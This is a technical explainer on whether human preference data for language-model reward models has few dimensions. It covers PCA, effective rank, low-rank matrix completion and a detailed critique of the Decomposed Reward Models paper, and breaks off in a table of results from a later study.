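# Principal component analysis of human preference data, and whether a few components capture most of preference alignment in language models

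## How preferences are measured, and what it means to say they have few dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that describes a large table of numbers by the few directions along which the numbers vary most. Researchers have applied PCA and related methods to records of people choosing between two answers from a language model. They want to know whether the many qualities people like or dislike in an answer, such as accuracy, tone, length and caution, reduce to a few underlying dimensions.

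The question matters because developers use these records for alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people want. If a few numbers could describe each person's preferences, a developer could adapt a model to someone after a short series of choices, and an outside reviewer could inspect every quality that the training rewards. If preferences had hundreds of dimensions, any short list would leave out things that some people care about. But "few dimensions" can refer to the answers, the average judgement, the differences between people or the changes inside a trained model, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

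### From comparisons to scores

A developer typically starts from a model that predicts text, trains it on example answers that people wrote, and then adjusts it using scores for the answers it produces. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Go, winning is a clear measure of success. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that helpfulness and summary quality have no such measure, so researchers must build one from human data.

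Preference data usually consist of pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, explains that this format is used because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Its running example comes from PRISM, a data set of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. The record contains the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but no reason for the choice. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, longer and more cautious, and any of these differences could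 have been the reason.

To get from choices to scores, researchers fit a reward model, which gives every answer to a prompt a single number. The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a score. Liu and colleagues therefore advise interpreting a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

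The score itself comes from an embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a prompt together with an answer. The list has 768 entries in the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. In the simplest reward model the score is a weighted sum of these entries:

r(x, y) = w · e(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, e(x, y) the embedding and w a list of weights of the same length. The reward head is the direction in embedding space that these weights define. Substituting the sum into the Bradley–Terry formula gives r(A) − r(B) = w · (e(A) − e(B)), so the predicted probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two embeddings. The difference vector, d, is the embedding of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Fitting the reward head means finding the w that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is ordinary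 logistic regression on the difference vectors.

A single comparison cannot distinguish a person who cares mostly about accuracy from one who cares only about caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding had only two entries, accuracy and caution, with (0, 0) for the Zuma answer and (1, 2) for the Ramaphosa answer. Weights of 1.5 on accuracy and 0.25 on caution give the Ramaphosa answer a lead of two points, and so a probability of 88% for the choice that the participant made. Weights of 0 on accuracy and 1 on caution give the same lead. Distinguishing the two people takes more comparisons, such as pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other more cautious.

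In commercial practice, developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and train the whole network on the comparisons, so the embedding changes along with the head. Researchers who study the dimensions of preference can instead freeze the embedding and fit only the head, which keeps the problem linear and lets them use the methods below. Fitting one head to everybody's choices together gives the population direction. They judge it by held-out accuracy, the share of choices outside the fitting data that it predicts correctly, where guessing gets 50%.

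### Principal component analysis, step by step

PCA starts from a table with observations as rows and features as columns. For preference data, each row could be one difference vector, with one column per embedding entry. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the aim as finding new, uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance.

1. Subtract from each column its mean, so that every feature averages zero.
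2. Compute the covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how far two features rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. They are perpendicular to one another. Each has an eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the data along that direction.
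4. Sort the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all.

The sorted directions are the principal components. Each proportion from the last step is one component's share of the variance, and the explained variance of any set of components is the sum of their shares.

If two features each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, they mostly rise and fall together. The first principal component weights both features equally and has a variance of 9. The second is perpendicular to it, contrasts one feature with the other, and has a variance of 1. Replacing the two features with the first component would therefore halve the number of columns and keep 90% of the variance.

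The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. A direction from short answers to long ones is the same component as one from long to short, and PCA does not identify which end people prefer. The result also depends on units, since doubling the numbers in one column quadruples its variance and pulls the first component towards it. The scale of an embedding's entries comes from the network's training, so readers may not notice a difference along a component with large variance.

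### Low rank and effective rank

"Few dimensions" can also mean that a table of preference scores has low rank. The rank is the smallest number of shared rows whose weighted sums can produce every row of the table. For example, a table of the scores that 100 users would give to 1,000 answers, with one row per user, has 100,000 entries. If its rank is 2, the whole table can be reproduced from two shared rows of 1,000 numbers each and two weights per user, which is 2,200 numbers in total. In work on language models, the shared rows correspond to a reward basis, a small set of reward heads that many users have in common. The weights are called user weights, and they express how much a person cares about each member of the basis.

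The two shared rows are not unique. Replacing them with their sum and their difference, and adjusting everybody's weights to match, gives the same 100,000 entries. A good fit at rank 2 is therefore evidence about the number of dimensions, but not about whether a particular row deserves a name such as "helpfulness". PCA removes most of this ambiguity by requiring the directions to be perpendicular and ordered by variance, but this is a mathematical convenience, and human values may not be structured that way.

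Tables of real data hardly ever have low rank in the strict sense, because noise adds a little variation in every direction. Researchers then ask how close a low-rank table comes, and they have to decide how much of a remainder they will tolerate. The effective rank avoids a cut-off. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, defined it as the exponential of the entropy of the spectrum:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

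The sum runs over all directions, and p is the share of each. The effective rank is 1 if one direction has the entire share, and k if k directions have equal shares. For shares of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.325 and the effective rank is about 1.38. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. They also gave an example with a four-by-four table of correlated variables, in which the ordinary rank stays at four while the effective rank falls as the correlation grows.

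Their definition takes the shares from the singular values of a table, so the effective rank depends on which table is used. The calculation above holds for a covariance matrix, whose singular values are the variances. The singular values of the centred data table are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so the ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, the shares become 75% and 25%, and the effective rank of the same data rises to 1.75. Effective ranks from two papers can be safely compared only if both used the same convention.

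Explained variance and effective rank can give opposite impressions of the same data set. Suppose ten directions each explain 5% of the variance and a thousand more divide the other half equally. Ten of the 1,010 directions then explain half of the variance, which sounds like strong compression, but the effective rank is 200.

### Three different tables

Researchers have decomposed at least three kinds of table built from preference data, and low rank means something different in each.

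| Rows and columns | One entry | What low rank would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors by features | One coordinate of chosen minus rejected | The two answers in a pair differ along few directions |
| Users by answers | The score one person gives one answer | Everybody's scores are mixtures of a few shared scorings |
| Answers by answers | How often one answer beats another | A few numbers per answer settle who beats whom |

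The table of difference vectors has no missing entries, because a computer can calculate every embedding. Decomposed Reward Models, a 2025 method, apply PCA directly to this table. The table's rows don't record who made each choice, so any disagreement between people has to be found afterwards.

Nobody observes the users-by-answers table directly. Each person compares a few pairs of answers, and each choice is noisy evidence that one entry in that person's row is larger than another. The table can have low rank whether users agree or disagree. If all users score answers identically, every row is the same and the table has rank 1. It also has rank 1 if half the users want exactly the opposite of the other half, because every row is then the same row multiplied by 1 or −1. To study how people differ, a researcher first has to remove the part of the scores that everyone shares.

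For the answers-by-answers table, *Ranking Recovery from Limited Comparisons using Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Levy, Vahid and Giryes, 2018) uses partial and noisy comparisons to estimate the probability that each item beats each other item. It then transforms the estimates into a matrix that would have rank one without noise, and uses that property to fill in the missing entries. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how a rank of one can arise. The odds that A beats B equal e^r(A) divided by e^r(B), so every row in a table of odds is a multiple of one shared row. The rank here counts the scores that each answer needs, not the qualities behind them, so a table can have rank one even if each score sums up a hundred qualities.

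### Origins in recommender systems

The low-rank view of preference is older than language models and comes from collaborative filtering, which predicts one customer's tastes from the behaviour of many. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix released more than 100 million ratings by about 500,000 customers of more than 17,000 films, and offered $1 million for a 10% improvement on its own predictions. About one in 85 cells of the customer-by-film table contained a rating. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009), written by members of the team then in the lead, describes their most successful approach. They gave each film and each customer a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, and predicted a rating from the product of the two lists. The strongest dimension in the Netflix data ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious drama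 and comedy with strong female leads, and the next ran from quirky independent films to mainstream formula films.

Koren and colleagues separated biases from the matching of customers' tastes to films, because much of the variation in ratings had nothing to do with matching. Nearly everyone likes some films better than others, and some customers give lower marks to everything. In their example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a critical customer named Joe rates films 0.3 below average, so his predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 before accounting for his particular taste. "Few" dimensions was also relative. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* were neighbours on a map of the first two dimensions, and a third dimension was needed to separate them. Koren and colleagues compared models with between 40 and 1,500 dimensions, and within each type of model,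 accuracy kept improving as they added more.

Netflix collected star ratings, whereas language-model developers collect pairwise choices. Lu and Negahban (2014) gave theoretical support for moving from ratings to choices in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*. They objected that existing methods for combining comparisons aimed at one ranking for everybody. They assumed a low-rank table of users by items, with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and proved that under those assumptions the number of comparisons needed to recover the table is of the same order as the number of explicit ratings would be. Since comparisons reveal only differences within a person's row, they fixed each row to sum to zero. A person's habit of rating everything low drops out of such data, but the general popularity of a film like *Titanic* stays in.

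In *Preference Completion*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) calculated how many comparisons each user must supply when users' preferences share a low-rank structure. With d₁ users, d₂ items and rank r, the number is about r(1 + d₂/d₁), up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do with substantially fewer. For the table of 100 users and 1,000 answers at rank 2, that is 22 comparisons per user, before constants and logarithms, compared with about 2,000 if each user were modelled alone. This reduction explains why the idea appeals to people who want to personalise language models. However, the result assumes low rank. Park and colleagues justified the assumption by the intuition that each user relies on a small set of features common to all items, but their theorem does not show that human preferences have this property.

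A shop has a finite catalogue, so the method can give each product its own column, but a language model has too many possible answers across all possible prompts for that. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which traces its method to this earlier work, instead computes the shared scores from embeddings.

### Four claims about few dimensions

A statement that preferences are low-dimensional can mean any of the following.

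- Answers vary along few directions. The evidence is the explained variance or effective rank of the difference vectors.
- Few directions predict the average choice. The evidence is the held-out accuracy of a population direction built from only a few components or features.
- People differ from one another along few directions. The evidence is how much accuracy a few user weights add to a model that already contains what everybody shares.
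- Preference training changes a model along few directions. The evidence comes from comparing a model's weights or internal activity before and after training.

A feature can account for most of the variation between answers without predicting which answer people prefer. Suppose answers differ only in length and correctness. In every pair, one answer is longer by three units and one is more correct by one unit, and the longer answer is the more correct one half of the time. If everybody always picks the more correct answer, the difference vectors (chosen minus rejected) are (3, 1) and (−3, 1) in equal numbers. The average square is 9 for length and 1 for correctness, so length accounts for 90% of the variation between answers. But a reward model that used only length would be right half of the time, no better than chance, while one that used only correctness would get every choice right.

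PCA makes the mismatch worse. Its usual first step subtracts the mean difference vector, which here is (0, 1), the direction on which everybody agrees. Length then accounts for 100% of the variance and correctness for none. A researcher can skip the subtraction, but then the components don't depend on which answer people chose, and would be the same if everybody had picked the less correct one. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns d into −d, and the minus signs cancel because the calculation uses only products of pairs of coordinates. Statisticians have known about a version of this problem for decades. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, disputed the growing belief that components with small variance are very rarely useful for prediction, and gave four examples in which they mattered as much as those with large variance.

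If the pairs stay the same but half of the people always want the longer answer and half always want the shorter, votes on every pair split evenly. The best population direction then has zero weight on both features, and adding more directions would not raise its accuracy above 50%. But people differ along exactly one direction, and one weight per user, positive for one group and negative for the other, predicts every choice. In the earlier population, where everyone wanted correctness, one direction predicted the average choice perfectly and people did not differ.

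The number of dimensions in human preferences does not determine how many directions a model changes in during training. A developer who rewards only correctness uses a one-dimensional score, but to raise it the model may have to change how it handles medicine, law and arithmetic, and those changes need not share a direction. Conversely, people may judge answers by dozens of qualities while training mostly makes the model wordier, because length was the easiest way to raise the score.

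## Principal components of chosen-minus-rejected embeddings

The most direct way to look for a few dimensions in preference data is to run PCA on the difference vectors. Luo, Yang and colleagues did this with about 550,000 comparisons in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Findings of ACL 2025), using each principal component as a separate reward head. They call these heads together Decomposed Reward Models. They wanted to recover qualities such as helpfulness, safety and humour from ordinary choices between two answers, because paying people to rate every quality separately is expensive.

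The paper's experiments test whether a modest number of directions can predict several kinds of choices. The paper also argues mathematically that directions of large variance should be directions of preference, but that argument contains an error, so it can't be used to support the experimental results.

### From difference vectors to reward heads

The comparisons come from a public collection that combines several sources. People made some of the choices, as in HH-RLHF, which covers helpful and harmless assistants, and GPT models made others, as in UltraFeedback. The method has five steps.

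1. Feed each prompt and answer to a fixed language model and record the embedding. It has 2,048 entries for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B.
2. Subtract the embedding of the rejected answer from the embedding of the chosen one.
3. Run PCA on the table of difference vectors.
4. Turn each component into two reward heads, one for each sign, since PCA does not determine which end people prefer.
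5. Collect a few labelled comparisons from a new user or topic, weight the heads by how well they fit those comparisons, and add up the weighted scores.

Each of the 2,048 components of the Gemma embeddings gives two heads, one for each sign, for a total of 4,096. Luo and colleagues limited the main comparison to 100 heads, which their appendix describes as 50 components in both signs. The PCA took less than a minute on CPUs, while training a reward model based on Llama 3 8B took one to two hours on a GPU. The PCA time excludes the embedding step, in which the language model has to process more than a million answers.

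The last step uses a softmax, a formula that turns losses into positive weights that sum to one:

weight of head k = e^(−L_k) / Σ_j e^(−L_j)

L_k is the average logistic loss of head k on the labelled examples, which is small when the head gives the recorded choices a high probability. Luo and colleagues rescale the features before computing L_k so that a few examples with large feature values do not dominate it.

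The rule adapts HyRe, a method that Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. They first train all their heads on the preference data, so that each head is a plausible interpretation of the choices. In HyRe, L is the number of examples that a head gets wrong. With five examples, a head with no errors gets e^5, or about 148, times the weight of a head that gets all five wrong. Luo and colleagues skip the training. They also average the loss instead of summing it, which makes their weights more even. A head with a loss of 0.3 gets only about 2.5 times the weight of a head with a loss of 1.2.

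### The argument that links variance to preference

Luo and colleagues justify PCA with a short derivation. They start from the usual way of fitting a reward head w, which maximises the average log-probability of the recorded choices minus a penalty λ|w|² that keeps the weights small. They assume that the difference vectors d have an average of zero. At the best w, the slope of this objective is zero:

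average of (1 − σ(w·d)) d − 2λw = 0

Here σ is the logistic function. For small scores, Luo and colleagues replace 1 − σ(x) with 1/2 + cx, where c is a constant whose value they leave open. The 1/2 drops out because the difference vectors average zero. What remains is

c S w = 2λ w

where S is the second-moment matrix, a table of the average products of every two coordinates of d. When the average of d is zero, S is the covariance matrix. The equation has the form that defines an eigenvector, so w would have to be a principal component. Luo and colleagues caution that the relation holds only approximately and under certain conditions, and that it does not make preference learning equivalent to PCA.

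The objection to this step is elementary algebra and does not come from a published critique. At x = 0, the logistic function has value 1/2 and slope 1/4, so 1 − σ(x) is approximately 1/2 − x/4 near that point, and c is −1/4. The equation becomes S w = −8λ w. The eigenvalues of S are averages of squares, so none is negative, while −8λ is negative for any penalty λ > 0. The only solution is therefore w = 0, a head that gives every answer the same score.

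The same conclusion also holds exactly. The logarithm of the logistic function is concave, so its average over a set of scores that average zero cannot exceed its value at zero. If the difference vectors average zero, no reward head gives the recorded choices a higher average log-probability than a coin flip.

Luo and colleagues also state the problem with w fixed at unit length, which rules out the zero solution. For centred data and small scores, the average log-probability is approximately −log 2 − v/8, where v is the variance along w. This is largest when v is smallest, so the best direction is the last principal component rather than the first.

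A reward head can learn from the data only if the difference vectors have a non-zero average. Call this average m. Keeping it in the equation gives

w = 2 (S + 8λI)⁻¹ m

where I is the identity matrix. If the components are the eigenvectors of S, the weight on component j is 2m_j / (s_j + 8λ), where m_j is the average difference along that component and s_j is its average square. A component with m_j = 0 gets no weight, however much the answers vary along it. For normally distributed difference vectors, the exact solution without a penalty points in the same direction as this approximation does with λ = 0.

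PCA uses only S, which stays the same if every choice is reversed, and centring removes m. Luo and colleagues report in their appendix that they ran PCA with the default settings of the software library scikit-learn. According to scikit-learn's *PCA* page, the function centres the data before decomposing it.

In a noisier version of the earlier example of length and correctness, people pick the more correct answer only most of the time. Length still has a second moment of 9 and a mean of 0, while correctness has a second moment of 1 and a mean of 0.5. The two features are uncorrelated. The first principal component is still length, which predicts no better than chance. Correctness has a standard deviation of about 0.87, so if the data are normally distributed, it predicts the preferred answer in about 72% of pairs. Without a penalty, the formula gives length a weight of 0 and correctness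 a weight of 1.

### What PCA can find that a single head misses

A better argument for PCA than the one in the paper is that it can detect features people disagree about. In the earlier example of people split between longer and shorter answers, the average difference in length is zero, so a population head gives length no weight. PCA can still detect length because the answers vary in length.

In the HH-RLHF data, preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness partly conflict. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one reward model on choices that favoured helpful answers and another on choices that favoured harmless ones. The helpfulness model predicted 73.0% of the helpfulness choices but only 32.6% of the harmlessness choices, while the harmlessness model predicted 32.1% of the helpfulness choices and 73.3% of the harmlessness choices. Since 32.6% is well below chance, reversing the helpfulness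 model's rankings would have predicted the harmlessness choices better. If a developer pools such data, part of the average difference between chosen and rejected embeddings cancels, but the variance remains.

However, a direction that nobody cares about also has an average of zero and can also have a large variance. British versus American spelling would be an example if users are indifferent to it. PCA does not distinguish disagreement from indifference, and separating them requires labelled choices from the people, or for the purposes, in question. The 50 components that Luo and colleagues keep are therefore candidates for directions of preference, and tests are needed to show that they are good ones.

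### Single components as reward heads

Luo and colleagues tested the heads on two benchmarks not used for the PCA. RewardBench is a standard test for reward models, with pairs of answers on ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) contains choices made according to a stated quality. The team used five of its categories: user-friendliness, narrative quality, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour. The baseline was a single reward head trained on the same 550,000 comparisons and the same fixed embeddings.

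The first component, head_0, did about as well as the trained head. On Gemma embeddings, it predicted 73.5% of RewardBench choices, compared with 73.3% for the trained head. On Llama embeddings, the figures were 86.9% and 86.2%, though a later table in the paper lists the trained head at 87.1% on the same benchmark. Luo and colleagues explain that head_0 is the most informative direction because it has the largest variance. They take the result as evidence that PCA can approximate preference learning.

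The success of head_0 may also come from earlier training on preferences, since both models were already reward models. The Gemma model appears to be Ray2333's *Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-baseline*, which has a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to that page, the developer trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same preference collection that Luo and colleagues later used for the PCA. The page for the Llama model, Ray2333's *GRM-llama3-8B-distill*, lists a different preference collection among its tags. Training a reward model pushes the embeddings of good and bad answers apart along one direction, much further for some pairs than for others. That direction is then likely to have a large variance, so PCA can find it even after centring. A language model not trained as a reward model would provide a cleaner test, but the paper's results for individual heads cover only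 the two reward models.

Other heads did better on particular qualities. On Gemma embeddings, head_9 predicted 96.4% of the humour choices, compared with 69.0% for the trained head. It also tied for the best score on user-friendliness, with 79.8% against 50.6%. Head_12 was best on both narrative quality and linguistic creativity. This supports the claim that one score leaves out information that the embeddings contain. It gives less support to the idea that each component has its own meaning, since head_9 and head_12 each came first in two categories. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the heads one by one.

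The best of 100 heads was picked using the test scores, which favours the heads over the single baseline. Each RPR category has only a little over 80 pairs. If the choices of 100 heads were random and independent, the best head would be right on about 64% of 84 pairs. Such luck can explain some of the smaller leads, but not the 96.4% on humour. On Llama embeddings, the best head scored 96.4% for scientific rigour and the baseline scored 94.0%, a difference of about two pairs.

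### Adapting to a quality from five or fifteen examples

A user of the method would not know in advance which head to pick, so in the second set of experiments Luo and colleagues weighted 100 heads with the softmax rule, using 15 labelled examples for each RewardBench category and 5 for each RPR category. They repeated this with 20 draws of examples. They also applied the rule to 100 heads with random weights, one set drawn from a uniform distribution and one from a normal distribution. The table gives the average accuracy. The last two rows use Gemma-2-9b-it, a language model trained to follow instructions and not as a reward model.

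| Embeddings and benchmark | Trained single head | Random heads, uniform | Random heads, Gaussian | PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model, RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Llama 3 8B reward model, RPR | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Gemma 2B reward model, RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3 8B reward model, RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
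| Gemma-2-9b-it, RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | not reported | 0.796 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | not reported | 0.830 |

The PCA heads have the best average in every row. On RPR with Gemma 2B embeddings, they raise accuracy by 18.6 points over the trained head, but the better set of random heads raises it by 13.4 points, 72% as much. With Llama embeddings, the better random set achieves 36% of the PCA heads' gain on RPR. On RewardBench, it achieves 67% of their gain with Gemma 2B and none with Llama, where both random sets do worse than the trained head.

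Much of the improvement on Gemma 2B embeddings thus comes from having many heads and a few labelled examples, whatever directions the heads point in. The trained head gets no such examples, so it has to apply the same ranking whether a category tests humour or scientific rigour, whereas the other methods use the examples to learn which quality is being tested. Luo and colleagues took the examples from the test data, but they made up less than 6% of each RPR category and less than 4% of each RewardBench category.

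Gemma-2-9b-it embeddings provide the clearest evidence for PCA. Compared with the trained single head, the PCA heads score seven points higher on RewardBench and five points higher on RPR, while random heads score one point higher on RewardBench and almost 12 points lower on RPR. Luo and colleagues say that the PCA heads beat the trained head by 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR, but those percentages match the comparison with random heads in their table. The relative improvements over the trained head are about 9% and 7%.

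PCA also did not help in some categories, which the averages do not show. On RewardBench with Llama embeddings, the whole gain comes from the harder chat questions, where accuracy rises from 68.4% to 75.5%. Scores for ordinary chat, safety and reasoning are slightly below those of the trained head. The uniform random heads do better than the PCA heads on safety with both reward models.

### How preference enters through the examples

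The weighting rule shows why heads without any information about preference can still make good predictions. Each principal component enters the set twice, as w and as −w. For each labelled example, let x be the score that w gives the chosen answer minus the score that it gives the rejected one. For the logistic function, log σ(x) − log σ(−x) = x, so the losses of the two copies differ by exactly the average of x. It follows that

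weight of w / weight of −w = e^(average of x)

If the average of x is 0.4, for example, w gets about 1.5 times the weight of −w. Adding the two copies leaves a net weight with the same sign as that average. The average of x is the mean difference vector of the labelled examples, rescaled and measured along w. The adaptation step therefore replaces the mean of 550,000 comparisons, which centring removed, with the mean of five or fifteen.

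The final reward head is therefore close to the average difference between chosen and rejected answers in the adaptation examples, restricted to the 50 directions from the PCA, with some weighted more than others. Apart from whatever the embedding model learned in its own training, all information about which end of each direction people prefer comes from the adaptation examples.

This also means the comparison with random heads was not quite even, because the appendix describes opposite copies only for the PCA heads. With equal weights, 50 components and their opposites add up to zero, so the combined PCA heads initially rank no response above another. A hundred random heads without opposites add up to an arbitrary direction, and the fairly even softmax weights leave much of it in place. Some of PCA's advantage may come from this difference rather than from the choice of directions.

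The large gap between the two random sets supports the same conclusion. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, normalised vectors from a uniform distribution centred on zero are spread almost the same way as those from a normal distribution. Yet the two sets score 84.8% and 77.1% on RPR with Gemma 2B, and their order reverses with Llama. Either the uniform distribution was not centred on zero, or the result depends heavily on which hundred heads the researchers drew. The reported standard deviations, about two points for Gemma, describe repeated draws of the adaptation examples.

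Two further baselines would settle much of this. The first would use 50 random directions, each in both signs. The second would use the average difference vector of the adaptation examples directly as a reward head, without PCA. If the second baseline predicted preferences as well as the PCA heads, restricting preferences to 50 directions would not have improved prediction.

The baseline with trained heads may also be weaker than it needs to be. Luo and colleagues trained an ensemble like that of Lee and colleagues, and it reached only 72.1% on RPR with Gemma embeddings, less than a point above the single head. The score stayed the same to three decimal places when they drew different adaptation examples. They conclude that the trained heads are too similar to one another. However, Lee and colleagues found that their weighting works less well with the logistic loss than with error counts.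 On a RewardBench subset called donotanswer, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with error counts, but only to 62.3% with the logistic loss. They attribute this to outliers, because a single one can have an unlimited effect on the logistic loss. Error counts might therefore improve the PCA heads as well as the baseline.

Better training of the whole reward model can matter more than any of these choices. Adapted PCA heads raise Gemma 2B's RewardBench score from 73.3% to 81.4%. Lee and colleagues started from a different reward model of the same size, which scores 88.4% without adaptation and 89.7% when their method adapts it with ten examples per data set.

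### How many components are a few

Luo and colleagues report that most of the strong individual heads come before index 40. They regard this as consistent with PCA, where each component explains less variance than the one before. It is hard to tell how many components the heads before index 40 represent. If the numbering covers 50 components in both signs, as the appendix suggests for the set of 100 heads, they could represent as few as 20. If the index counts only components, they represent 40.

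The adaptation experiments give a second estimate. Luo and colleagues varied the number of heads from 10 to 140, and accuracy kept improving up to about 100. Under the appendix's convention, 100 heads correspond to about 50 of Gemma's 2,048 components, so more than 97% of the directions seem unnecessary for these tests. But 50 components is still several times the number of qualities in the tests, and far more than a person could keep in mind as a list of what users want.

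Neither number measures the dimension of human preferences, because the useful number of heads depends partly on the number of adaptation examples. With three examples, fewer heads sometimes gave better results, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of weighting many heads from little data. A component that matters to some people can look useless in such an experiment because five examples are too few to fit its weight.

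The experiments also leave the small components largely unexplored. Luo and colleagues suggest that the best accuracy levels off at 100 heads because the most meaningful directions are among them, but they leave open whether the last 100 heads contain noise or meaningful subtleties. Jolliffe gives examples of low-variance components that matter for prediction, so the small components are worth checking. A direct test would compare the first 50 components with 50 from the middle or end of the list, using the same adaptation examples for each group.

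They also do not report how much variance the first component, the first 50 or any other group explains, so the size of the remainder is unknown. They use "few" to describe the number of useful heads. *From Weights to Words* (2026) plots the share of variance that each component explains for embeddings of moral dilemmas, films, wines and language-model answers.

The fitted weights suggest that different tasks use different numbers of components. On Gemma embeddings, ordinary chat depends mainly on the first few components and reasoning mainly on about the first 50. For harder chat questions and safety, the weights are spread more evenly over all 100. Keeping only the first few components would probably hurt ordinary chat least.

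Luo and colleagues then computed correlations between the weights for different qualities. The weights for narrative quality correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and for linguistic creativity, while the weights for scientific rigour correlated at −0.35 with those for narrative quality and −0.46 with those for ordinary chat. The high correlations are evidence that these three of the five RPR categories reward much the same thing in an answer. Success on all five is therefore weaker evidence of flexibility than it would be if the categories were unrelated.

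### Qualities in place of people

Luo and colleagues present their method as a way to adapt to new users, but each "user" in these tests is a benchmark category. In the humour category, for example, the preferred answer is the one that better fits a request for humour. A head can succeed there by detecting humour, without capturing how any particular person trades humour against accuracy or length. The tests are therefore evidence that embeddings contain directions for several recognisable qualities, and that a few examples can identify the relevant one.

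The task is harder for individual people than for such categories. All five examples from the humour category reflect the same quality, so even a crude average of them is informative. One person's five choices might concern a recipe, a legal question and three pieces of code, with a different quality deciding each. Luo and colleagues' weights also stay fixed across prompts, so someone who wants jokes in a wedding speech but none in medical advice would need either heads that already take the prompt into account or a different set of weights for each kind of request.

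The PCA pools the training data without identifying who made each choice, so a component with large variance could reflect differences between people, topics or the language models that wrote the answers. In the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the opposing choices came from two kinds of task, and the same person could make both without contradiction. To find out whether people differ along only a few directions, researchers need several choices from each identified person.

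## How much variance ten or fifteen directions capture

Luo and colleagues did not report how much variance their principal components explain. *From Weights to Words*, a 2026 preprint by Zachary Wojtowicz, Ayush Nayak and Jacob Andreas of MIT, reports such figures for moral dilemmas, films, wines and answers from language models. Even the best ten or fifteen directions leave out most of the variance for moral dilemmas, films and wines. Ten directions still helped to predict individual people's choices in the two cases the team tested with participants.

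### From reasons to directions

A single choice reveals little about the reasons for it. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student likes small classes, not names early in the alphabet. A reward head fitted to embeddings has no common-sense knowledge to separate plausible reasons from implausible ones. Their five-stage method therefore asks a language model for plausible reasons and then looks for each one in the embeddings.

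1. Draw 100 pairs of options, ranging from similar to very different.
2. Ask the language model for five reasons to choose each option in a pair. The prompt asks for general tastes that would apply to many other pairs. This produces about 1,000 reasons.
3. Have the model merge the reasons into about 50 themes, and the themes into a short list of named dimensions. Each dimension comes with a description of its low and high ends.
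4. For each dimension, ask the model which of two options has more of the quality. It makes about 30 such comparisons per option and sees each pair in both orders. A Bradley–Terry model turns the consistent verdicts into a score for every option.
5. Fit a direction in embedding space that reproduces those scores as closely as possible. The fit uses ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

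The embeddings have 4,096 entries. The resulting dimensions include humour, action and emotional depth for films, and conciseness, structure, clarity and depth for language-model answers. None of the five stages uses human choices, whereas *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) looks for readable features in choices people have already made.

Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the numbers ten and fifteen, which are not findings about human taste. They used ten dimensions for dilemmas and films and fifteen for wines and language-model answers, roughly the point where more dimensions captured little additional variance. For dilemmas and films, they started from a longer list and kept the ten dimensions with the most variance, which slightly raises the figures below.

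### Coverage, ratio to PCA and independence

The team evaluated each set of directions with three measures. All three use the differences between two options drawn at random from the collection.

- Coverage is the share of the total variance that lies within the space spanned by the named directions. Since the named directions overlap, the calculation first replaces them with perpendicular directions that span the same space, so that no variance counts twice.
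- The ratio to PCA divides the variance that the named directions hold by the variance of the same number of leading principal components. A ratio of 100% would mean that the named directions did as well as possible.
- Independence is 1 if a dimension is uncorrelated with the others and 0 if the others determine it completely. At 0.9, the other dimensions together predict 10% of its variance.

| Options | Named directions | Coverage | Ratio to PCA | Mean independence |
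|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% | 0.876 |
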